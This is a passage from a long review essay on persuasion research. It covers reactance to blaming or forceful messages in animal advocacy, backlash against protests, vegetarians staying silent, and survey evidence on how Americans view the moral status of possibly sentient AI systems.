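The manipulation check remained weak (*p* = .063), perhaps because it came at the end, after participants had had a chance to defend themselves. The flyers also differed less in how blaming they seemed (0.22 standard deviations) than in how willing people were to change after seeing them (0.34). If feeling blamed caused the whole effect, the first difference should normally be larger.

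Chance, the late timing of the check, or another difference between the flyers could explain this. The absolving flyer excuses the reader, but it also names a culprit and offers to reveal a secret. People may have responded well to it because they were curious or angry at the industry, not because they felt less accused.

### How consistent are the three studies?

Shulman and colleagues pooled the three studies and found that the blaming flyer produced less support than the absolving one (*d* = 0.20, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.32) and less willingness to change (*d* = 0.18, 0.05 to 0.31). They describe these effects as fairly small but clearly significant.

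The studies behind these averages disagreed considerably. The pooled figures imply that the effects in Study 2 were about 0.06 for support and slightly below zero for willingness to change. For willingness, two studies found an effect above 0.3 and the largest found none, which is more disagreement than chance easily explains. Averaging in a way that allows for real differences between studies gives a confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.5, which includes zero. The pooled effect on support is more robust.

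Blame seems to have put off the younger people whom the researchers recruited through social media and on campus, and to have had little or no effect on a paid panel. The first group may be more relevant to an animal charity, since it resembles the people who see such campaigns online. But no one has shown why the two groups responded differently, so it is hard to predict whether blame will put off a new audience.

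### Is blame harmful, or is absolution helpful?

Comparing the blaming and absolving flyers with a neutral one helps show whether avoiding blame or adding absolution matters more for an advocate's own flyer. In Study 3, support was 0.47 points lower after the blaming flyer than after the neutral one, and only 0.19 points higher after the absolving flyer. Most of the gap between the blaming and absolving flyers therefore seems to come from blame lowering support, as Shulman and colleagues concluded.

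The evidence for this is weak. The difference in support between the blaming and neutral flyers wasn't significant even in a one-tailed test (*p* = .089), and the difference in willingness to change was significant only in a one-tailed test (*p* = .038). The paper reports an effect size of 0.02 for the difference in support, which would mean the two flyers had practically identical effects, but the reported averages and standard deviations give about 0.19. Detecting a difference of 0.19 reliably takes about 435 people per group, and Study 3 had just over 100.

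Reactance followed a different pattern. It was only slightly higher after the blaming flyer than after the neutral one (3.04 against 2.88), and most of the difference among the flyers came from lower reactance to the absolving one. Shulman and colleagues call the difference between the absolving and neutral flyers significant in their discussion, but they report a *p*-value of .076 in their results.

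The blaming flyer didn't raise reactance clearly above the neutral level, as it should have if reactance were the main reason that blame lowers support. Reactance also had a modest role in the mediation analysis. The indirect effect on support was −0.14 points through reactance, compared with −0.44 through denying that veganism is a moral question. The larger figure is hard to interpret, however, because someone who doesn't see veganism as a moral question has already expressed an attitude towards it. The researchers had originally planned to include that survey item in their measure of support.

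The wording of their reactance scale adds to the uncertainty. One item, "I feel angry that this message tried to pressure me", combines the first two steps of Dillard and Shen's model. A reader who felt angry because the flyer called him violent might well agree with this item. The average score after the blaming flyer was also below the midpoint of the seven-point scale, so most readers were probably not very angry.

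Shulman and colleagues warn that blaming campaigns "may even backfire", but their experiments can't test this, because every participant read a flyer about animal suffering.

### Angry faces, jokes and hotel signs

Bünzli and colleagues varied the pictures in appeals to use public transport or other sustainable travel, but kept the words the same within each comparison. Their first experiment had 240 Swiss participants, all clearly on the political left or right, who each saw six images. People felt more threatened by a man looking angry than by the same man looking happy (2.62 against 2.07 on a five-point scale). Photographing a person from below, so that he seemed to loom over the viewer, had a smaller effect (2.61 against 2.36). The largest effect came from showing a polluting traffic jam marked with a cross beside a train marked with a tick, instead of only the train (2.58 against 1.81).

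A second experiment, with new images and 259 people from German-speaking countries, found the same three effects. In both experiments, people who felt more threatened reported more reactance and judged the appeal less effective. Bünzli and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind or drove less, and people can misjudge what will persuade them. About 35% of the responses in the first experiment showed no threat or reactance.

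Images can therefore make people feel pressured too, even when a poster's text never says "must." But the angry face may not have worked through pressure alone. Someone glaring out of a climate poster seems to disapprove of the viewer, so the face could also produce anticipated reproach. If people who felt judged also said that the image was trying to pressure them, their answers to the threat questions would reflect that reproach as well.

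Conservatives felt more threatened than liberals by the climate appeals in general, but the angry or looming images didn't widen the gap. A friendlier picture should help with both groups, though conservatives would probably still feel more pressure.

The evidence on whether humour reduces reactance is mixed. In April 2021, Richards and colleagues showed 190 Americans who weren't fully vaccinated a made-up post attributed to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Half saw "You MUST get a COVID-19 vaccine as soon as you are eligible!" and the others saw a polite request. Half of each group also saw a joke suggesting that anyone who had survived a children's ball pit needn't worry about what is in the vaccine.

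The forceful wording made people feel more threatened (3.97 against 3.09 on a seven-point scale, a *d* of about 0.6), with or without the joke. The joke had two opposite effects on reactance. People who found the post funnier were less angry and critical, but the joke also increased reactance regardless of how funny they found it, and this increase was nearly twice as large as the reduction. Richards and colleagues suspect that the joke made the agency seem flippant and disrespectful towards people with doubts.

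The overall harm was small, and the sample was too small to estimate it well. Most participants also already viewed the vaccine favourably. But an animal advocate has even more reason for caution, because joking about slaughter could suggest that she doesn't take it seriously.

In *Hotels re-explored*, Ekelund and Bergquist (2023) tested messages closer to a quiet request. In their first experiment, 2,004 Americans imagined finding a sign in a hotel bathroom. The standard sign told guests they could show "respect for nature" by reusing their towels. Another said the hotel had already cut its energy and water use and asked guests to help it continue.

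The second sign provoked less reactance (2.59 against 2.89 on a seven-point scale), possibly because the standard sign implies that guests who want fresh towels don't respect nature. The paper gives the effect size as 0.43, but calculating it from the standard deviations in its table gives about 0.22. The difference in reactance didn't affect how many towels people intended to reuse, which was high for both signs.

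Their second experiment asked 2,540 British meat-eaters to imagine a similar message on a breakfast menu, encouraging them to choose a vegetarian dish. Average reactance ranged from 4.40 to 4.71 depending on the message, compared with 2.59 to 2.89 for the towels. The comparison is rough because the samples came from different countries, but a gap this large fits Brehm's idea that people defend the freedoms they care about most, since few people feel strongly about getting a fresh towel.

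Only one of the four alternative messages increased vegetarian choices compared with the standard one. It told guests the hotel had already donated to an environmental organization on their behalf, and asked them to help recover the cost by choosing a vegetarian dish. Judging from the reported statistics, it raised the share of vegetarian choices by about eight or nine percentage points. It also had the highest average reactance of the five messages, though barely higher than the standard one (4.71 against 4.62).

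These results are compatible, and they show that people can feel pressured and still comply, at least in a hypothetical hotel scenario. The donation made guests feel more obliged to choose a vegetarian dish, and a guest who orders one out of obligation can truthfully report feeling pressured. Ekelund and Bergquist also measured reactance after people had chosen their dish, and they used only the questions about perceived threat, leaving out anger and counter-arguing.

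### What can advocates change?

Of the ways to reduce reactance, avoiding commands has the most evidence. Forceful language raises reactance in many studies, and "could" or "please consider" is easy to substitute. This softer wording loses some moral force, because people don't normally describe avoiding a serious wrong as something to consider. An advocate can partly avoid this by stating her view without giving an order. "I think killing animals for food is wrong" keeps the moral claim intact and lets the reader decide what to do. But it still implies a judgment of people who eat meat, so it should reduce reactance more than it reduces anticipated reproach.

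Explaining the reason for a request may also help. In *Don't touch that dial*, an experiment on smart thermostats that change their own settings, people who received a justification for the change reported less anger (by roughly 0.3 standard deviations) and fewer negative thoughts (by roughly 0.4). This finding probably doesn't transfer well to moral advocacy. A justification for turning down the heating is unlikely to offend anyone, but an animal advocate's justification is that the reader's dinner required an animal to suffer, which is the part of the message the reader is most likely to resent.

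The case for absolving the audience is weaker than the Israeli experiments first suggest. The absolving flyer did better than the blaming one in two of the three experiments, but in Study 3 it showed no clear advantage over the neutral flyer in support or willingness to change. Participants in that study also rated the absolving flyer about as blaming as the neutral one (3.96 against 4.01). An advocate could therefore get most of the benefit by leaving blame out, without telling people they are innocent.

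This matters because absolution can require an advocate to say something she doesn't believe. Shulman and colleagues stress that the absolving frame excuses people's past behaviour without reducing their responsibility for what they do next. But the excuse is that people didn't know, and many omnivores do know roughly how farms treat animals. The excuse also no longer applies once they have read the flyer. The neutral version avoids the problem by describing what happens on farms without assigning blame, but this means the advocate can't say that consumers are responsible.

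Advocates can also remind people that the choice is theirs. Richards and colleagues report from earlier research that such reminders, added at the end of a message, can reduce reactance, but mainly when the rest of the message is forceful, so they seem to offset reactance that milder wording would have avoided. Warning people in advance that a message may annoy them works mainly when the language is already mild. Most of the research they build on concerns health messages, so it is uncertain how well either technique works when the advocate thinks one of the options is morally wrong.

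When an animal advocate's leaflet tells readers "It's your choice," they may take it to mean that nobody will force them to give up meat, which she can say honestly. They may instead take it to mean that either choice is fine, in which case she has undermined her main point to make them more comfortable. Readers who take it the first way may feel less pressure but still assume that she will think less of them for eating meat. The reminder can therefore reduce reactance, but it's not clear that it reduces anticipated reproach.

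Asking people to eat less meat, instead of none, should in theory provoke less reactance because it threatens less of their freedom, but none of the experiments described here compared the two requests. The smaller request might also counter one of the defences in Study 3, where people who read the blaming flyer felt less able to change their diet than those who read the absolving one. People would find it harder to claim that they can't manage a meatless Monday than that they can't become vegan. But even small requests can feel intrusive. Meat-eaters who were asked on the hotel menu to choose a single vegetarian breakfast still reported far more pressure than people who were asked to reuse a hotel towel.

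Whether asking people to eat less meat compromises an advocate's position depends on why she objects to meat. If she is concerned about the number of animals that suffer, the request is consistent with her view, because each meal without meat helps. If she thinks that killing an animal for food violates its rights, asking people to do it less often sounds like permission to continue. She can call the reduction a first step, but an omnivore who realizes that she will later ask for more may feel as pressured as if she had asked him to give up meat entirely.

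## Does disliking the advocate make people reject the cause?

Disliked advocates tend to be less persuasive, but experiments rarely find that a message turns its audience against the cause. Studies of animal-rights protest are the main exception. Some supporters also keep quiet to avoid being disliked, an effect that doesn't show up in surveys of opponents.

### Harsher on vegetarians, softer on meat

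In Minson and Monin's second study, the group that rated vegetarians more harshly was also slightly less in favour of eating meat, which the researchers hadn't predicted. At the end of the questionnaire, all 255 students rated their agreement with five statements about eating meat, such as "Meat is necessary to a healthy diet," on a seven-point scale where higher means more in favour of meat. The harsher group, who had thought about vegetarians' judgement before rating vegetarians, averaged 4.92. Those who had rated vegetarians first averaged 5.15.

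Minson and Monin explain this by the order of the tasks. Both groups had thought about being judged before they answered the questions about meat. One group rated vegetarians in between, which gave it a chance to retaliate. The other had rated them before thinking about being judged, so it could defend itself only by defending meat. If this is right, people who have already criticized the advocate feel less need to attack the cause as well.

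To check this, Minson and Monin asked 37 more students the questions about meat without first making them think about being judged. They averaged 4.85, closer to 4.92 than to 5.15. This suggests that derogating vegetarians didn't make students more sympathetic to vegetarianism than usual, but at most removed their need for another defence.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. The difference between the two main groups was small (*d* of about 0.21) and not statistically significant (*p* < .10). The extra group adds little evidence, because an average from 37 people is uncertain by about 0.4 points in either direction, so the true average could easily be 5.15. Minson and Monin call their explanation speculative and ask for more research.

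The difference became significant (*p* < .03) only after they adjusted for how harshly each student had rated vegetarians. They adjusted because, within each group, the students who were harshest on vegetarians were also the most in favour of meat, which could hide a difference between the groups in the opposite direction. But the order of the questions had changed the ratings of vegetarians, and adjusting for something the experiment has changed can produce a difference where none exists.

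In their figures, each extra point of harshness towards vegetarians went with 0.55 points more support for meat, and thinking about judgement first made students 0.17 points harsher. The adjusted analysis assumes these students should have been about 0.09 points more in favour of meat (0.55 × 0.17) and adds this to the gap, which grows from 0.23 to 0.32. It would have added the same 0.09 even if question order had no effect on anyone's view of meat.

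Timing may also explain the result. Students who thought about judgement first then answered ten questions about vegetarians' traits, so the feeling of being judged could have faded before they reached the questions about meat. The others went straight from thinking about judgement to the questions about meat. An experiment could test this by giving some students ten questions about an unrelated subject instead, though it would need about 355 people per group for 80% power if the true *d* is 0.21.

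Minson and Monin connect their result to the psychologist Serge Moscovici's idea that people can come to agree with a minority privately while still rejecting it in public. De Groeve and colleagues propose something similar for vegan advocacy, and add that the private change often comes later. If so, experiments that question people minutes after a message would miss the change. But until someone measures it, advocates could explain away almost any failure by saying that the change will come later.

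In the same study, dislike and disagreement were only weakly related. Harsh ratings of vegetarians correlated with support for meat at .25 in one group and .19 in the other. Both scales were noisy, which lowers correlations, but correcting for this raises the larger one only to about .37. Many students must have felt unfriendly towards vegetarians without especially favouring meat, or the other way round.

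### The same article from a "typical" feminist

The psychologist Nadia Bashir and her colleagues tested more directly whether an advocate's image affects her influence. As the University of Toronto's *Haters* (2013) recounts, they first found that people saw feminists and environmentalists as militant and eccentric. They then had 89 students read a profile of a journalist, followed by an article she had supposedly written on the need to support women's rights. One version of the profile presented her as a feminist who fitted the stereotype, another presented her as a feminist who didn't, and a third didn't mention any commitment to feminism.

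Students who thought the stereotypical feminist had written the article were less inclined to act on it, for example by joining a women's rights initiative on campus. An experiment on environmentalism with 140 Americans had the same result. Faunalytics, an animal-advocacy research group, reports in its summary *The Ironic Impact of Activists* that the stereotypes also made people less willing to associate with the activists.

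Bashir's comparison suggests that activists put people off by looking militant or odd, rather than by having a principle and promoting it. Students responded better to the article when they thought its author was a feminist who didn't fit the stereotype. Bashir herself suggested more broadly that activists' enthusiasm for social change may be what undermines them.

It is less clear that dislike was responsible. A reader may expect a militant author to leave out the other side and discount her article for that reason, even if he likes her. The comparison also can't show whether the article backfired, because all the students read it. The stereotypical feminist may have persuaded them a little, but less than the others did. With only about 30 students per group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about *d* = 0.7 or larger, so the true effect may well be smaller than the one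 it found.

### When the advocate seems to be doing wrong

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The activist's dilemma*, studied advocates who give people a stronger reason to dislike them. They ran six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to the psychology website Psyciencia. The movements included animal rights, opposition to abortion, and opposition to Donald Trump. Feinberg and his colleagues call a protest extreme if people see it as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both, such as blocking a highway or vandalizing property.

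In *Extreme action costs popular support for protest movements*, Feinberg reports six experiments, in all of which people supported a movement less when its protests were more extreme. In five of them, people also supported its central cause less. These effects were largely independent of people's ideology and earlier views, so extreme tactics can put off even natural sympathizers.

The fall in support for the cause is surprising, because blocking a road doesn't affect whether animals can suffer. Feinberg and his colleagues think support fell because people identified less with the movement, meaning they felt they had less in common with it. In the last three experiments, people who saw the protest as immoral felt less emotional connection to the movement, identified with it less and supported it less. Like the earlier mediation tests, these results don't show that each step caused the next.

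These experiments fit the claim that disliking the advocate harms the cause, but this dislike differs from do-gooder derogation. The vegetarian at the dinner irritates the omnivore because she may be behaving better than he is, whereas someone who blocks a highway irritates drivers because she seems to be behaving worse than they are. Evidence that apparent wrongdoing can damage a cause therefore doesn't show that apparent virtue does too.

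Even extreme protest doesn't always reduce support for the cause. *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (DeWeerdt, 2025) describes research in which extreme protests risked turning people against the group responsible but may have increased their concern about climate change.

Dislike of one advocate can also help another. *Better for Animals*, Animal Charity Evaluators' review of the evidence on protest, cites polling in which protests by the disruptive climate group Just Stop Oil were associated with more support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. An omnivore who is put off by a vegan shouting at him might likewise find a friend's suggestion of a meatless Monday more reasonable. But other studies have found that radicals discredit moderates too. Recent research suggests that moderates are more likely to benefit when people see them as clearly distinct from the radicals.

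### How often does a message backfire?

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, set out exactly what a backfire, which they call backlash, would require. Each person *i* has two possible attitudes, the one he would express after seeing information in favour of a position and the one he would express without it:

effect on person *i* = *Y*ᵢ(information) − *Y*ᵢ(no information)

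Information backfires on a person if it leaves them agreeing with the position less than they would have without it. Nobody can observe both attitudes in the same person, so researchers compare the averages of randomly assigned groups. These experiments can demonstrate backfire but can't rule it out completely. If the informed group agrees less on average, the information must have backfired on at least some people, but it may also have backfired on a minority even when the group agrees more on average.

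Guess and Coppock therefore looked for it among people who already disagreed with what they were about to read, since it was most likely there. They ran their first experiment in June 2016, soon after a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida, when Americans were arguing fiercely about guns. A nationally representative sample of 2,122 people had already been asked whether they supported stricter gun laws. Some of them then saw graphs from an invented academic article, with evidence either for or against gun control, and the rest saw no evidence.

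Guess and Coppock found no backfire among supporters or opponents, either in this experiment or in two others they ran on Mechanical Turk. People who changed their minds generally moved towards the evidence. The researchers concluded that backfire is "the exception, not the rule". *Errata*, a later list of corrections to the published paper, covers eight mistakes, none of which changes a conclusion.

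They also looked at the spread of people's attitudes for signs of a hidden minority. If information moves most people one way and a few the other, attitudes should become more varied. They report that this didn't happen in the gun-control experiment. However, their preprint gives standard deviations of 0.04 for attitudes and standard errors of the same size, which is impossible in groups of about 700 people. Those figures therefore can't support the conclusion, though it may still be right.

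Other researchers have found backfire, though not reliably. Guess and Coppock cite an experiment by Nyhan and Reifler (2010) in which corrections to news stories about weapons in Iraq seemed to strengthen the false belief. Wood and Porter later tried 36 versions of that experiment on various issues and found backfire in only one. The evidence is better for vaccines. One study found that correcting a false belief made people who were already wary of vaccination less willing to vaccinate, and a second study replicated the result.

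These experiments mostly tested information without an advocate whom participants could dislike. Two unknown academics who present a graph of gun deaths don't imply that the reader is a bad person. The results should reassure an advocate who wants to publish facts about farms, but they are weaker evidence of how an omnivore reacts to hearing those facts from someone he thinks despises him.

### Do animal-rights protests put people off animals?

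An experiment by Menzies and colleagues (2023) comes closer to testing this. According to Animal Charity Evaluators, people in Britain and Australia read about either a vegan protest or a control protest. Those who read about the vegan protest had worse attitudes towards vegans and defended eating meat more strongly, whether or not the protest was disruptive.

Since disruption made no difference, the explanation that fits the blocked highways doesn't fit here. The fact that vegans were campaigning may have been enough to make people defend meat, as the theory of anticipated reproach would predict. The result also looks like a real backfire, because the comparison group read nothing about veganism. But reading about a protest differs from hearing the protesters' arguments. Defending meat on a questionnaire may also be a way to relieve discomfort, so it doesn't show that anyone went on to eat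 more of it.

A second experiment, run online in Britain, compared three kinds of campaign: disrupting a horse race, openly taking sheep from where they were kept, and blockading KFC drive-throughs. The researchers combined each with one of three messages, which appealed to love of animals, described the harm done to animals and the environment, or presented plant-based food as the solution. Most combinations worsened attitudes towards animals and made people less supportive of pro-animal policies and less willing to act. The KFC blockade did the most damage and the horse-race disruption the least.

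That ranking is consistent with anticipated reproach, because more people eat fried chicken than go to the races, so the protesters blockading KFC are criticizing more of the audience. But the blockade also inconveniences customers, which could explain the ranking too. A protest against KFC that didn't get in anyone's way would help separate the two explanations.

The best-documented case outside the laboratory is the group Animal Rising's disruption of the Grand National, a British horse race, in 2023. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, surveyed people immediately afterwards. Those who had heard of the protest had more negative attitudes towards animals than those who hadn't. Six months later, awareness of the protest no longer predicted attitudes.

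This may mean that the protest did some harm that later wore off. But the researchers couldn't control who heard about it. Racing fans were probably among the first to know, and they may already have had less sympathy with animal activists. If news of the protest later reached a broader public, the link could have faded without anyone changing their mind. British attitudes towards animals in general improved over the same six months, but many other things could have caused that.

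Bad publicity for an industry can also leave public opinion almost unchanged. Rice, Hemsworth and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of a Negative Media Event on Public Attitudes*, surveyed Australians by telephone before and after a media campaign exposed cruelty to sheep exported by sea. They found no apparent difference in concern for sheep welfare, attitudes to red meat farming or trust in farmers. People interviewed after the campaign did think sheep were less comfortable on ships. They seem to have learned this specific fact without changing their general attitude or becoming more defensive.

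The exposé was journalism rather than protest, so viewers could be angry at the exporters without feeling accused by an activist. It resembles Shulman and colleagues' absolving flyer in this respect. The exposé's modest result suggests that removing the disliked messenger may prevent a backlash but do little to persuade people.

Animal Charity Evaluators concludes that protests seem less promising for changing public opinion than for attracting media coverage, recruits and donations. This judgement is more credible because the group wants animal advocacy to succeed. It has only low to moderate confidence in the conclusion, because most of the evidence comes from case studies and from questioning people soon after the event.

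Protesters don't always need the public's approval, however. The Humane League and its allies threaten to demonstrate against food companies that won't stop buying eggs from caged hens, and many companies have given in. Their managers may detest the protesters and agree anyway. Animal Charity Evaluators notes that these campaigns also involve negotiation and petitions, so nobody knows how much the protests contribute.

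Pressure of this kind can backfire when campaigners use violence. A British campaign to close the animal-testing company Huntingdon Life Sciences frightened other businesses into cutting ties with it, partly by firebombing employees' cars. The company survived, many activists were prosecuted, and the authorities introduced new measures against activism.

### Supporters who keep quiet

These studies are all about how people react to advocates, but a cause also loses support if its sympathizers are too worried about that reaction to speak. Bolderdijk and Cornelissen (2022), in *How do you know someone's vegan?*, tested this in the Dutch city of Groningen. They recruited 93 people, mostly students, about two-thirds of them vegetarian and most of the rest vegan. Each joined a staged group discussion about meat-free products with three actors who presented themselves as meat-eating participants.

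Before the discussion, the moderator passed round a petition asking supermarkets to stock more vegetarian and vegan food. The three actors read it first and declined to sign. The moderator told half the groups that she had signed it and the other half that she hadn't. She told every group that nobody should feel obliged to sign.

Bolderdijk and Cornelissen left out three people who guessed the experiment's purpose and one who was not vegetarian. They compared the other 89 with an earlier pilot in which 22 vegetarians and vegans privately said whether they would sign two versions of the petition.

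| Situation | Signed, or said they would |
|---|---|
| In private (pilot) | 39 of 44 answers (88.6%) |
| After three refusals, moderator hadn't signed | 23 of 44 people (52.3%) |
| After three refusals, moderator had signed | 38 of 45 people (84.4%) |

Nearly half of the vegetarians and vegans whose moderator hadn't signed failed to support a request that would have made their own shopping easier. Support was 32 percentage points higher when she had signed (95% confidence interval roughly 14 to 50).

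The comparison with private answers is less reliable. Saying you would sign a petition is easier than signing one, and nobody was randomly assigned to answer in private. The researchers' test also treats the pilot's 44 answers as coming from 44 people, but 22 people gave two each. The gap is still significant if we correct for this, but its exact size is uncertain.

The comparison between the two moderators was randomized, but it probably overstates how much an ally helps. A moderator who says she hasn't signed is effectively a fourth person declining, so the difference between the groups combines the encouragement of an ally with the discouragement of another refusal. A third group in which the moderator didn't mention her own choice would have shown how much each contributed.

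It is also unclear what the silent participants were afraid of. Bolderdijk and Cornelissen think they didn't want to seem judgemental. During the discussion, a few participants volunteered remarks that fit this explanation, such as "I am not a fanatic vegetarian" and "I'm not judging meat-eaters." But people also go along with a group on matters that have nothing to do with morality. In Solomon Asch's experiments, which inspired this one, some people agreed with a unanimous group about the length of a line even though they could see the group was wrong.

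The researchers expect that vegetarians would conform much less over something like a brand of beer, but they didn't test this. They did test two versions of the petition, one based on animals and the environment and the other on personal health, and participants were about equally likely to sign either. If fear of seeming judgemental kept participants from signing, the health version should have made signing easier, unless they thought it sounded judgemental too.

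Whatever the reason, this loss of signatures wouldn't show up in a survey of omnivores' attitudes. It would have happened even if the three meat-eaters at the table had been indifferent to vegetarians, because it depends on the reaction that supporters expect. They may expect a worse reaction than they would get. Most hosts in Laffan and Howard's study, for example, said they would happily provide a vegetarian meal.

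Silence may also slow the spread of the cause. Bolderdijk and Cornelissen cite research in which people were more likely to give up meat if they thought more and more others were doing so. If vegetarians hide their views, people underestimate how many there are, including other vegetarians who don't want to speak up alone.

The researchers add that the supporters who speak up may be an unusual group. If the vegetarians who worry most about seeming judgemental stay quiet, omnivores will mostly hear from those who worry least, and may conclude that vegetarians in general are preachy. That reputation would give the quiet ones another reason to say nothing. Nobody has tested this whole cycle, but the experiment suggests a simple way to interrupt it. Before anyone else had a chance to refuse, the moderator mentioned that she had signed. That was all she said, and she didn't argue for vegetarianism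 or criticize anyone who ate meat.

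## How do people now respond to claims that AI systems matter morally?

Few Americans think any existing AI system is sentient, meaning able to feel pleasure or pain, so someone who advocates for an AI system has to argue that it can suffer, which animal advocates rarely have to do for a cow. People want less protection for an AI than for animals even when researchers ask them to assume the AI is sentient. The studies behind these findings measured attitudes to AI systems and to policies about them, but not attitudes to the advocates.

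### The AIMS survey

The main source on trends in attitudes to AI systems and policies is the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The Sentience Institute, a donor-funded research group, has run it since 2021 with samples that match the US adult population on age, education, income and other characteristics. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2021 and 2023 waves, which had 3,500 participants in total. In 2023, 18.8% said that some AI was already sentient, and 37.7% supported legal rights for sentient AI. Support for banning the development of sentient AI was 61.5% in the main survey that year and 69% in a supplementary survey.

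The latest published wave dates from November and December 2024. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, report that 17% of 1,099 adults thought sentient AI already existed, 45% thought it didn't and 38% weren't sure. The 17% is not significantly different from the 2023 figure. Support for a ban was 66%. The comparable figures are those from the main surveys (58% in 2021 and about 62% in 2023), not the 69%. The eight-point rise since 2021 is more than sampling error would normally produce. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, mentions a 2025 wave, but its results don't seem to be out yet.

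A ban could appeal to people who want to spare AI systems from suffering, or to people who are afraid of them. In the first wave of the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) found that caution about developing sentient AI was associated with seeing AI as a threat, but not with moral consideration for sentient AI. This suggests that fear matters more, so an advocate for AI moral status can't assume that the 66% are sympathizers.

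Answers in the first wave also depended heavily on wording. Of the 1,232 participants, 75% agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect, but only 48% agreed that they deserve to be "included in the moral circle". Most thought AI should be subservient to humans. These percentages exclude people who answered "No opinion", so the share of Americans who agree with each statement is somewhat lower.

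Pauketat and her colleagues recorded their predictions beforehand and found more moral consideration for AI than they expected. Being vegan also predicted greater moral consideration for AI, which suggests that some people who would speak up for AI already belong to a group that omnivores find preachy. But vegans made up only 0.5% of the 2024 sample. If the 2021 sample was similar, the finding depends on about six vegans.

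### How much protection would a sentient AI deserve?

In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Martínez and Winter (2021) asked 1,061 US adults to assume that AI capable of feeling pleasure and pain exists. Participants rated how much the law protects various groups, including sentient AI, and how much it should, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (as much as possible). They also said whether each group includes at least some "persons", and whether it should be able to sue in at least some cases.

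| Group | Protection now | Protection wanted | Includes persons | Should be able to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the country | 61.9 | 93.7 | 91% | 91% |
| The environment | 40.4 | 84.8 | 54% | 61% |
| Animals | 40.8 | 73.0 | 48% | 48% |
| People living over 100 years from now | 24.9 | 63.0 | 62% | 41% |
| Sentient AI | 23.8 | 50.0 | 33% | 35% |
| Corporations | 79.7 | 48.1 | 54% | 67% |

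Sentient AI ranked last on personhood and lawsuits, and second to last on desired protection. Disbelief in AI sentience can't fully explain this, since participants were asked to set it aside. Martínez and Winter infer that most people don't think the capacity to feel is enough for legal rights. Some participants may still have found such an AI hard to imagine and answered with an ordinary chatbot in mind.

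Participants wanted about twice as much protection for sentient AI as they thought it had. Martínez and Winter suggest that people may see it as even more neglected than other neglected groups. That interpretation depends on comparing ratios of desired to perceived protection. In points, participants wanted a smaller increase for sentient AI (26) than for animals (32) or the environment (44).

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar ranking from a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers. The survey covered "subjective experience", which includes perceiving things as well as feeling pleasure or pain. Both groups supported protecting AI systems with subjective experience much less than protecting animals or the environment, and about as much as protecting businesses.

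More respondents agreed than disagreed that such AI systems should be respected, protected by law and cared for like pets. But they were largely divided on whether to protect the systems' welfare for its own sake, which is the question that matters most for AI moral status. They gave the least support to autonomy, rights such as voting, and rights to things like energy and software updates. They were much more supportive of giving AI systems duties, such as honesty and accountability for their actions.

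The researchers' answers warrant more caution than the public's because only 6.2% of those invited took part. But the invitation didn't mention subjective experience, so interest in the subject probably didn't determine who replied.

### Doubt about the facts

Dreksler and colleagues asked how confident people would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration. The public's median answer was 67%. The public's median estimate of the chance that any AI already had subjective experience was 5%, rising to 30% by 2034 and 60% by 2100.

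Three-quarters of the public put the current chance at 25% or lower, and three-quarters wanted at least 40% confidence. So roughly half or more must have put the chance for the systems of 2024 below the level of confidence they wanted. The medians alone can't establish this, because they don't show how close each person's two answers were.

People can reject an advocate's claim about current AI because they think it is false, without feeling judged or pressured. Low support for AI rights is therefore poor evidence of defensiveness. This problem arises less often with meat, where omnivores and vegans disagree mostly about what an animal's suffering requires of people.

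### Why two surveys disagree about a ban

In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 31% of the public agreed with an outright government ban on AI with subjective experience, and 41% disagreed. In the AIMS survey later that year, 66% supported a ban on sentient AI.

Some of the difference comes from who took part. Dreksler and colleagues recruited the public through Prolific, a platform where people complete studies for pay. The AIMS researchers also gave their survey to 1,510 Prolific users, and 57% supported a ban. Prolific users also showed less moral concern for AI, despite being more liberal and about twice as likely to be vegetarian or vegan. Martínez and Winter used Prolific too, so both surveys may understate how much protection Americans would give a sentient AI.

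The response options also explain part of the gap between the two surveys. Dreksler and colleagues offered a neutral midpoint, whereas AIMS participants had to choose a side or answer "No opinion", which excluded them from the percentage. Among people who took a side in Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 43% (31 out of 72) supported a government ban, still well below the 57% in AIMS.

The rest may depend on who is supposed to act. Dreksler and colleagues also asked whether developers should never choose to build such systems, and 41% of the public agreed while 31% disagreed. Among those who took a side, 57% agreed, the same share as in the AIMS Prolific sample. Many people seem to want companies to avoid building these systems without wanting the government to force them.

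In the same survey, 85% of the public agreed that developers should start putting safeguards in place now. This was the most popular precaution, but it is weak evidence of concern for AI, because the statement didn't specify whom the safeguards would protect, and most of the public (59%) thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it.

People's objections to particular ways of treating AI are just as ambiguous. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) reports how acceptable people found 20 ways of treating AI systems, with higher scores meaning more acceptable. Thanking an assistant was rated the most acceptable. Analysing an AI employee's decision-making without telling it scored 4.12, forcing a personal AI to do tasks it was programmed to refuse scored 2.64, and deceiving an AI during development about its intended use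 scored 2.44. The ratings depended mainly on how risky, dishonest or unnatural each treatment seemed. Someone who objects to overriding an AI's refusals may therefore be worried about what the AI would then do rather than about the AI itself.

### Can a short text change people's minds?

Two sets of experiments come closest to advocacy. In one, by Lima and colleagues (2020), short texts correcting misconceptions about AI and robot rights raised support for such rights, according to Anthis and colleagues. The experiment measured attitudes to AI systems and their rights, not to the people who wrote the texts.

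*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 American Prolific users. Participants read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant". Some read that Corion could turn itself on and change its own goals. Others read that it had moods and felt "intense pleasure" when a breeze cooled the room. In the last two experiments, participants read that Corion had both capacities, only one, or neither.

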